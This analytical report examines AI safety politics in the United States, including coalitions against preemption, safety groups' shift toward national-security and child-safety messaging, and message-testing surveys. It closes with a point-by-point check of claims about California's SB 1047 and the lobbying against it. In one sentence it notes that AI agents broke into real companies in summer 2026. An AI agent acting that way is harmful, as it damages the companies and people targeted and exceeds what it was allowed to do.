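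Child-safety groups agreed that companies should be held responsible for harm to children but disagreed about how. Fairplay and Encode wanted companies to have a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that age checks would force everyone to show identification to use the internet. The same objection applied to Hawley's GUARD Act, which, as introduced in October 2025, required chatbot companies to verify their users' ages.

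### An alliance or separate vetoes

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, joked in April 2026 about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". On September 15 his institute brought Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists participants including clergy of several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The institute had published 33 principles for the movement in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

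This is evidence of coordination, which was much less visible in the summer of 2025. But a safety organization organized it, and the principles were general enough for people with incompatible bills to accept. In July 2026, Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund, announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). An established alliance would have needed such a project less. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) also found that the populist right had no super PAC of its own on AI in the midterms.

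Blocking a law takes much less agreement than passing one. A governor who wanted to keep a deepfake law, a parent who wanted to sue a chatbot company and a researcher who feared extinction could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it. Anyone trying to revive preemption could therefore try to satisfy one group at a time. In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Such a deal might satisfy some parents' groups, but safety advocates might lose California's law on frontier models, and people who object to preemption on principle would gain nothing.

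The evidence so far suggests that these were separate groups blocking the same effort, though they had begun to form an alliance by late 2026. Data centers are the most likely subject of a joint law. After the Republicans' losses in November, Hawley urged his colleagues to act before they gave up their Senate majority and called for a national moratorium on data centers. Ocasio-Cortez already had a House bill for one, with support from several other Democrats, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

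## How safety organizations answered and changed their message

While populists attacked technology companies for their own reasons, safety organizations had to answer the charges against them and find a way to talk to a Republican government. They accused the industry of running the same kind of paid influence campaign it complained about. Many also began to talk less about extinction and more about national security, China, children and jobs.

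### The advocates' account of the backlash

The strongest version of the safety advocates' account is that a few companies and investors with a lot of money at stake exaggerated the effects of modest rules, then made a scientific concern look like the belief of a sect. The first part of this account fits at least one prominent case, Andreessen's comparison of Biden's order to OPEC.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long sympathized with effective altruism, offered good evidence for the second part in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey shows that the worry extends well beyond one movement,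 though not that it is correct. Alexander also pointed out that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is a weaker reply to the charge of regulatory capture, because a founder can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his own firm.

Tyler Johnston tried to show who was spreading the charges. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group and one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so he has his own dispute with the industry. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that tens of millions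 of people saw. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or the White House.

The timing is poor evidence of coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same resignation. Johnston also picked the accounts by searching for people who pushed these arguments, and he found heavy posting from some with no known industry ties, including a few on the left. His data better support the narrower point that many people who called AI safety a bought campaign had financial backing too. He accepted that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism for it.

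The advocates' account leaves out that some opponents, such as the founders of e/acc, had objected to AI regulation before there was any bill. It also leaves out that some advocates wanted much more than the modest bills contained. The 2023 open letter called for a pause, so a company could reasonably suspect that a reporting rule was only the first step.

### Criticism from within the field

Several people who shared the advocates' worries thought the advocates' opponents had found real weaknesses. Leicht, in *No more neutral experts*, argued that AI safety policy had its early successes because advocates shaped people's first encounters with AI, and that this approach no longer worked. The first expert to explain a new technology to a senator has a lot of influence, but by 2025 most senators had also heard from investors, parents and unions. Leicht thought a new label such as "AI security"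 would not solve this problem.

Others complained that the field was too small and too elite. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) called for a broader base that would include people who had lost their jobs. A reader replying on Transformer objected that unemployment is a problem of AI governance, not safety, and that extinction would affect everyone equally. This position is consistent, and a group may reasonably choose to work on one disaster, but it gives people who have lost their jobs little reason to join.

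The field had especially few conservatives. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers and found that fewer than 2 percent identified as conservative. Its staff reported this in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published soon after Trump's election. They also noted that five Democrats and no Republicans had signed a recent letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, and suspected that members of both parties would have signed such a letter a few months earlier.

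Funding was another weakness. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many safety groups therefore depended on one couple's priorities, and a critic who discredited the couple could damage all of them at once.

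### From extinction to security, children and work

The change of message is easiest to see at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023. Its political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, describes its purpose as supporting policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to national security. CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* has four headings, and none of them mentions extinction or loss of control:

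- **Chip manufacturing:** more federal money, skilled immigration and faster permits, so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not cripple American AI.
- **Compute security:** stricter enforcement of export controls, a registry of advanced chips, and hardware that stops a chip from working in an unauthorized country.
- **Malicious use:** safeguards against attacks on infrastructure, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty on providers of advanced models to know their customers.
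- **Global cooperation:** American leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes, and joint work on export controls and standards.

In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, the CAIS Action Fund wrote that the United States had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology" (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*). In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) calls the institute a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Isaac Harris, a 23-year Navy veteran who had advised the Secretary of Defense on China, became the institute's director.

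Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, had never put extinction first. Eric Gastfriend, who had run a health startup, and Brad Carson, a former congressman who later helped found Public First, founded the group. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) listed three areas of work, beginning with "current harms" such as algorithmic bias and interference in elections. By late 2026 the group had renamed this area "Protecting Americans" and devoted it to rules for minors, chatbot companions, scams and privacy. It dropped the topics that conservatives associated with censorship, but it also became more explicit about dangerous AI. Its third area now includes the "misalignment of powerful systems", whereas the launch announcement had mentioned only emerging threats.

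Encode also moved away from the language of the left. It began as Encode Justice, which EFF (2024), a digital rights group, described as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" with more than 1,000 student members. It had advisers on criminal justice, climate and labor as well as national security, and later dropped "Justice" from its name. On its 2026 website, Encode takes credit for a provision in the annual defense law under which only the president can order a nuclear launch, however much AI the military uses. It also says it persuaded senators to tell DARPA to prioritize work on AI reliability and interpretability. Encode may exaggerate its part in these successes, but both suggest that safety measures can get through Congress more easily as defense policy.

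The Future of Life Institute sought new audiences, including the clergy and parents at its Pro-Human Assembly, but kept its message about loss of control. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain and now also lobbies in Washington, continued to warn legislators openly about extinction. Other groups spread the same warning through online video creators. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where creators who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to tell their followers that AI could wipe out humankind.

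Conservatives also started their own groups. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, launched the Alliance for Secure AI in June 2025. He complained that companies were selling AI as a "miracle cure" and that few people were asking what they might be giving up, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. In *Our Priorities*, the Alliance calls for standard tests of advanced models before and after release. This is close to what safety advocates wanted in 2023, but the Alliance presents the tests as a matter of accountability, economic stability and national security.

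The Alliance for a Better Future followed on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House proposed light federal rules for AI. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), it brought together conservative organizations and advocates of children's online safety. The group promised to protect children, workers and the country, and released a video of parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots (Alliance for Better Future, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, 2026). Brad Littlejohn, who joined the group, wrote that conservative AI policy had barely existed until recently (Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*). People like him were concerned first with children and family, so not every such group is an AI safety organization presenting itself as something else.

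### The distance from effective altruism

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, the same month that David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The foundation changed its name mainly because it now worked with many donors, while outsiders still saw it as the staff of one couple. It also said that people confused it with better-known organizations, and that "Open" had referred partly to a degree of transparency it no longer practiced, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert.

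The explanation does not mention effective altruism. The introduction to *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), a *Vox* interview with the chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls the foundation's association with the movement inescapable. There is no direct evidence that the foundation changed its name to escape this association, though such a wish would be understandable. The stated reason is credible. The foundation said it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. Its leaders had also debated a new name that February, months before Sacks's attack but well after Politico's 2023 articles.

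When the foundation changed its name, it also stopped listing grants in one central database, and each program now shows its own featured grants. This change attracted less notice but may matter more to critics, because it may make Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count of the movement's spending harder to repeat.

Other people in AI safety broke with effective altruism over ideas. Dan Hendrycks (2026), the director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, and some would count a machine's well-being equally with a person's. Two months later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the companies and that "humanists"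 should take over. This criticism resembles Josh Hawley's attack on transhumanism. It is a more serious break than a change of name because it disputes the movement's values.

Despite this, opponents kept using the label. Johnston recorded that in September 2026 the White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

### Translation or concealment

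The organizations could argue that their new message kept the same aims and gave a different audience reasons that mattered to it. A senator who cares about Chinese spies and a researcher who fears a runaway system can both want laboratories to guard their models. AE Studio's staff pitched alignment to Republican lawmakers in 2024 and found them receptive once the lawmakers understood how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model. The staff advised others against "feigning allegiance" and wanted more real conservatives to do this work.

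In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng (2026) wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them. But he objected to organizations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. He compared the likely result to the exaggerated fear of nuclear power, which he blamed on oil companies. Ng had a side in the dispute, since he supported the White House plan to override state laws on AI development, but his complaint about insincerity would apply whoever made it.

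Some groups spoke differently to donors and to the public. The American Security Fund describes its work as confronting threats to national security and protecting America's technological leadership. Its sister charity, the American Security Foundation, sought $2.25 million over three years in *Organization Overviews*, an undated funding request, for an "AI safety communications hub" that would make AI safety a mainstream, nonpartisan cause. The document is public and the two aims are compatible, but the fund's name alone would not suggest that AI safety was such a large part of the plan.

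A useful way to judge these appeals is to ask whether the proposed rule makes sense for the reason its supporters give. A limit on chatbots that flirt with children does, even if the person lobbying for it worries more about extinction. A chip registry makes sense for a senator who cares only about smuggling to China. But it would be misleading to promise an accountant that testing AI for dangerous capabilities will save accounting jobs.

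Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came close to recommending this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They proposed mobilizing people around jobs and children, and expected the resulting "policy demand" to produce measures against AI risks in general. They published the strategy openly, so "concealment" is too strong a word. But the workers they hoped to mobilize might end up with a law that did little for them.

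### Whether talk of China feeds a race

The China argument could also change the policies that safety advocates asked for. AE Studio's staff told Republicans that America had to be the first to build AI that reliably stays under American control, since a system that escaped control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. They said this did not require slowing progress, and proposed a government research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They admitted that the program would fund the kind of research their company does.

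One reader answered with a story about two drivers playing chicken. Both are sure they can turn in time, but each waits a little longer, hoping the other will turn first, until neither has room. Another reader thought Republicans would be less willing than Democrats to end a race with China because they see China as the greater threat. But a supporter of AE Studio's approach pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and that being tough on a rival does not rule out a deal.

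The harm the message does depends partly on the policy that comes with it. Export controls can slow Chinese laboratories, giving American ones more time to test their models without losing the lead, while more chip factories and faster permits at home let American laboratories move faster. The CAIS Action Fund supported both kinds of policy. The rhetoric may cause more lasting trouble, because a group that has urged Congress to stay ahead in a race will find it awkward to ask for a pause later. JD Vance had already cited the same race as a reason to avoid safety rules.

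By November 2026 some advocates wanted to appeal to the left instead. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), by the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, describes AI safety as a fight against corporate power and warns against treating Anthropic as an ally. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits. This message is hard to combine with a request for federal money and faster permits for chipmakers.

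The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the movement could tolerate the contradiction. His *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) argued that donors should fund partisan groups on both sides, because support from a politician on one side does not make a popular cause unpopular on the other. Trump, for example, had retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism. The argument depends on AI safety already being popular, and the advice would have been much riskier in 2023.

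### How the messages performed

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the most direct test of the new messages. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so a typical person saw every message about three times.

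Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest. The wording mattered less than the theme, with exceptions. For example, one message in the voice of a user, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest people, which gives some support to the security language that several groups had adopted.

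This method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages could all have been persuasive and still finished last. Nobody checked whether anyone signed a petition afterwards. The ranking also came from people who wanted to mobilize the public, including staff of a campaign agency. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

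People can also worry about several dangers at once. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. People worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about catastrophe did not make them less worried about those harms. This is evidence against critics who thought extinction talk would crowd out concern about bias or privacy, at least among the public, though a congressional committee with time for only one bill might behave differently.

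A message's tone may matter as much as its subject. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a study of 1,200 Americans in which a fearful message about extinction raised people's sense of danger the most, but a more hopeful one produced more support for regulation. Organizations that want a law passed should therefore be careful about judging their messages by how much they frighten people.

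Polls commissioned by advocacy groups are less informative. *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (The Daily Signal, 2026) cites one by OnMessage Strategies in which 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI, a position few real candidates would claim.

In September 2026 the message that had finished last in the 2025 test reached a huge audience. In a resignation post, Coxon accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Johnston reported that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. Some people still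 dismissed the warning as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

The episode does not refute the 2025 test, since an insider's resignation is very different from a survey message. Americans were also already unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centers, and Coxon's warning followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, an example campaigners did not have in 2023 or 2025.

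## Would California's SB 1047 have harmed startups and open models?

Safety advocates accused the industry of exaggerating the effects of modest rules. SB 1047 is a good case for checking this because each side made specific claims about the bill's text. But Scott Wiener amended the bill several times between February and August 2024, so a claim that was true in April could be false by the time the legislature passed the bill.

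### What the bill required

Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that committed serious crimes with little human oversight. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

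These duties applied only to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

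The California Legislature's draft of April 16 was considerably stricter, and the California Legislature's draft of June 5 was somewhere in between.

| | April 16 | June 5 | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance with fewer | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same, plus fine-tuning that costs over $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
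| Confidence in safety | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities, or follow the full set of precautions | "Reasonable assurance", or the full precautions | "Reasonable care" |
| Lying in a safety filing | Perjury | Perjury | Existing civil liability for false filings |
| Shutdown | All copies in "a person's" control | Exception for copies under open licenses | Only copies that the developer controls |

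The largest changes came on August 15. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day.

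### A startup that fine-tunes an open model for $5 million

In the summer of 2024, the bill would not have affected a startup that downloaded an open model and spent $5 million adapting it for hospitals, because no open model was large enough to be covered. The most computing anyone had used to train a model was about 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024).

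Suppose the startup instead used a later open model that was above the threshold. Its $5 million would still be less than the $10 million needed to make it a developer under the final bill, so it would not have to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or file anything with the state. According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, responsibility for the modified model would stay with the original developer. The final wording was muddled on this point, because its definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" mentioned only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but the startup would have no duties under either reading.

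On August 2, before the $10 million floor existed, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was only partly right, because the text then had no dollar limit for fine-tuning but did have a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, this startup's $5 million would buy 5 × 10^24, one sixth of that threshold. Computing would have had to become six times cheaper before the bill applied to it. That could have happened within several years, so the $10 million floor fixed a real flaw.

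The firm also wrote that Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4 already exceeded the limit. But that limit applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The limit for models trained from scratch, as these three were, was 10^26, and none of them reached it.

The startup could still have suffered indirectly. If Meta had decided that releasing its next model was too legally risky, the startup would not have been able to adapt that model.

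### A company that trains a $150 million model

A company that spends $150 million on computing for one model, and uses more than 10^26 operations, would have had real work to do. Before training, it would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build the ability to shut it down;
- write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and make senior staff responsible for following it.

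Before release, the company would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it would have had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026, it would also have needed an annual outside audit.

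No one knew what all this would cost, though even $10 million would have added less than 7 percent to the computing bill. Uncertainty was probably a greater burden than cost. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety, and *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* noted that leading researchers disagreed about which protections were appropriate. A company could have spent a lot on safety and still not known whether a court would consider it reasonable.

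Such a company might well call itself a startup. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that several AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models. The bill's threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to money raised, and it excluded salaries and data. A few well-funded young companies would probably still have exceeded it, and Wiener was wrong to say flatly that the bill did not cover startups.

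### Whether developers could have gone to prison

The startup accelerator Y Combinator and about 140 startups wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. This was false even of the stricter drafts, because perjury requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. The April draft also protected a developer that wrongly but honestly claimed an exemption, as long as the developer reported the mistake in time and stopped using the model until it complied.

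An executive who knowingly lied in a safety certificate could have gone to prison under the drafts before August 15. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the main venture capital trade association, described the risk more accurately as imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities.

Andreessen Horowitz's subtler objection was that executives would have to swear to the size of harms nobody could measure. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless. That was a fair prediction, since companies already pad their financial disclosures this way. Wiener removed the perjury clause less than two weeks later.

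### Whether the bill would have ended open release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, therefore argued that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. Wiener replied that he had never meant the rule to apply to copies outside the developer's control.

The April draft supported Li's fear more than Wiener admitted. It defined a shutdown as covering every copy controlled by "a person", without saying which person. Wiener narrowed this in June, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that one part of the revised definition still seemed to include openly released models. The August text limited the whole shutdown rule to models the developer controlled. The claim about shutdown was therefore a reasonable reading of the early drafts, but it was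 wrong about the bill that passed.

The duty of reasonable care was a more lasting problem for open models. Brookings noted that a committed person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that has released a model's weights also can't block a user who asks about nerve agents, as it could if it only sold access through its own servers. If tests showed that a covered model could give serious help to someone making a weapon, the bill would probably have prevented its open release.

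SB 1047 would not have restricted most open models, because they were too small or not dangerous enough. It could still have made Meta more cautious about releasing its largest ones. People who think powerful models should be open regardless of what they can do would consider that a serious drawback, while Wiener's supporters considered it the purpose of the bill.

### Whether liability was unlimited

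The final bill capped fines at 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the $150 million model, the caps would be $15 million and $45 million. The April version applied the percentages to all development costs except labor and did not require the attorney general to show harm.

The bill did not cap damages. The attorney general could ask a court for compensation, punitive damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers. A company whose negligence led to a billion-dollar cyberattack could therefore have owed far more than the maximum fine.

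The bill did not cap a developer's liability, as opponents said, but ordinary negligence law has no general cap either. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. Andreessen Horowitz answered that California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have a contract. Both statements can be true. The bill would have made some cases easier to bring, but only the attorney general could have sued under it.

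### Whether companies would have left California

Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted that compliance costs could drive businesses away.

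Wiener (2024) argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that leaving California would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The final definition of a developer did not mention California, which supported the firm's objection. Courts might still have applied the bill to a company in Texas that sold its model to Californians, as Wiener expected.

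In 2024, nobody could prove or refute the prediction that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. Relocation was plausible for a company near the bill's threshold with few Californian customers, but much less plausible for a small startup, because the bill imposed no duties on it and leaving would have taken it away from the state's investors and engineers.

### What supporters overstated

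Wiener wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This was wrong, because the bill then allowed suits before any harm occurred. Wiener limited that power in August at Anthropic's request. Brookings then overstated the change by writing that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text required actual or imminent harm only for fines, and injuries short of a catastrophe were enough. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before anyone was hurt, although Calvin noted that California courts grant one only to prevent irreparable injury.

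Supporters also stressed that the bill covered no existing model, a point Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) made in August. This was true, but it would not have stayed true for long. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, the computing power used for the largest models doubles in about six months, and one doubling would have taken the next Gemini Ultra to the bill's threshold.

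Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch" was fair for a startup but less so for a large laboratory. He said the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would test their models, but the bill went much further, adding a yearly audit, a ban on risky releases and the possibility of a lawsuit.

### The rival polls

Each side commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the question:

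- **AI Policy Institute**, a think tank that favors regulation, found support among Californians rising from about 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. The last question described safety tests, and liability for developers whose models caused catastrophic harm after they failed to take precautions.
- **California Chamber of Commerce**, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Its question described a new agency, fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies", and "orders from state bureaucrats".
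- **YouGov**, for a co-sponsor of the bill, found 78 percent support among registered voters nationwide. The question mentioned AI systems that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.
- **David Binder Research**, for the Center for AI Safety, found that 77 percent of Californians supported a similarly worded proposal.

The Chamber's question was the most misleading, because only a company that had spent over $100 million on computing for a model could face such fines. The supporters' questions, however, mentioned no drawbacks. The polls show that most people like the idea of safety testing, but give little indication of how many would have accepted slower development or fewer open models in return.

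### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not those uses involved important decisions or sensitive data. He did not mention prison, open models or companies leaving the state.

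His first objection has some merit, as DeepSeek's inexpensive model soon showed. But the obvious remedy, regulating cheaper models as well, would have burdened startups much more than SB 1047. His second objection applies to harms such as biased hiring, where how a model is used matters most, but less well to biological weapons, because a model that a company deploys to write recipes may still answer a question about pathogens.

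Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. He wanted rules based on evidence and pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, whose mission the Trump administration later narrowed.

### What the later laws reveal

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the closest test of the predictions. It requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and SB 1047 contained a version of each requirement. There was no obvious exodus of AI companies from California in SB 53's first eleven months, and AI founders were still celebrating federal policy at a San Francisco conference in October 2026. This is evidence against the broadest warnings that a California safety law would drive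 the industry away.

Experience with SB 53 is only limited evidence of how SB 1047 would have worked. SB 53 doesn't include the provisions opponents feared most, which were a shutdown rule, a yearly audit and a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's RAISE Act is even newer than SB 53.

There is a little more evidence on audits, since the six companies that signed the White House accord apparently do not consider them ruinous. But those companies chose the terms themselves, and none is a startup. Data on the companies' compliance costs would be better evidence, as would data on whether developers start keeping their training budgets just below a legal threshold. The prediction about open models remains untested, because SB 53 lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model as long as it makes the required disclosures.

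## The trade groups and think tanks that fought state bills

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A smaller set of trade groups, venture capital firms and free-market think tanks led the public campaign. Many of them also fought SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025. Both bills became law, but lost some of their strictest provisions along the way.

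### Who the opponents were

Large technology companies can fight a bill through trade groups without signing every letter themselves. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. TechNet also represents large companies. NetChoice is best known for suing states over social media laws. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, represents businesses in general.

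The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. That is a small sum for the companies these groups represent, and it covered many bills besides SB 53. Companies also lobbied directly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in about a year.

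Investors had their own coalition, the American Innovators Network. The network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* lists Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Scale AI among its partners. The network said it spoke for "Little Tech", although Meta had invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in June 2025.

The think tanks included the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group based in Utah. Their funding is harder to trace, because American charities do not have to publish their donors' names. Two older networks gave the movement a presence in many states. Americans for Prosperity, which Charles and David Koch founded, organizes volunteers to press for lower taxes and lighter regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills.

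### Letters and testimony

Staff of California legislative committees summarize or reprint arguments from letters in their analysis of a bill, so a letter can reach every member who votes. The groups that write can also testify at the hearing. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11, about a month after Wiener introduced SB 1047, arguing that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Two weeks later, a coalition led by CalChamber (2024) told the same committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety.

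Trade groups sent letters against the bill at successive stages. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6, before the committee decided whether the bill would advance. After Wiener's large concessions of August 15, a coalition still opposed the bill in a letter posted by CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and communications companies. The coalition argued that the bill would affect not only "Big Tech" but also independent laboratories and academics.

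Democrats were the opponents' most useful allies, since their party controlled the legislature and the governor's office. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 15 and to the speaker of the Assembly four days later. They acknowledged the amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems in its basic design. Trade groups publicized such criticism, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's. They weren't necessarily behind it, since a representative from the San Francisco Bay Area has plenty of her own reasons to worry about the industry.

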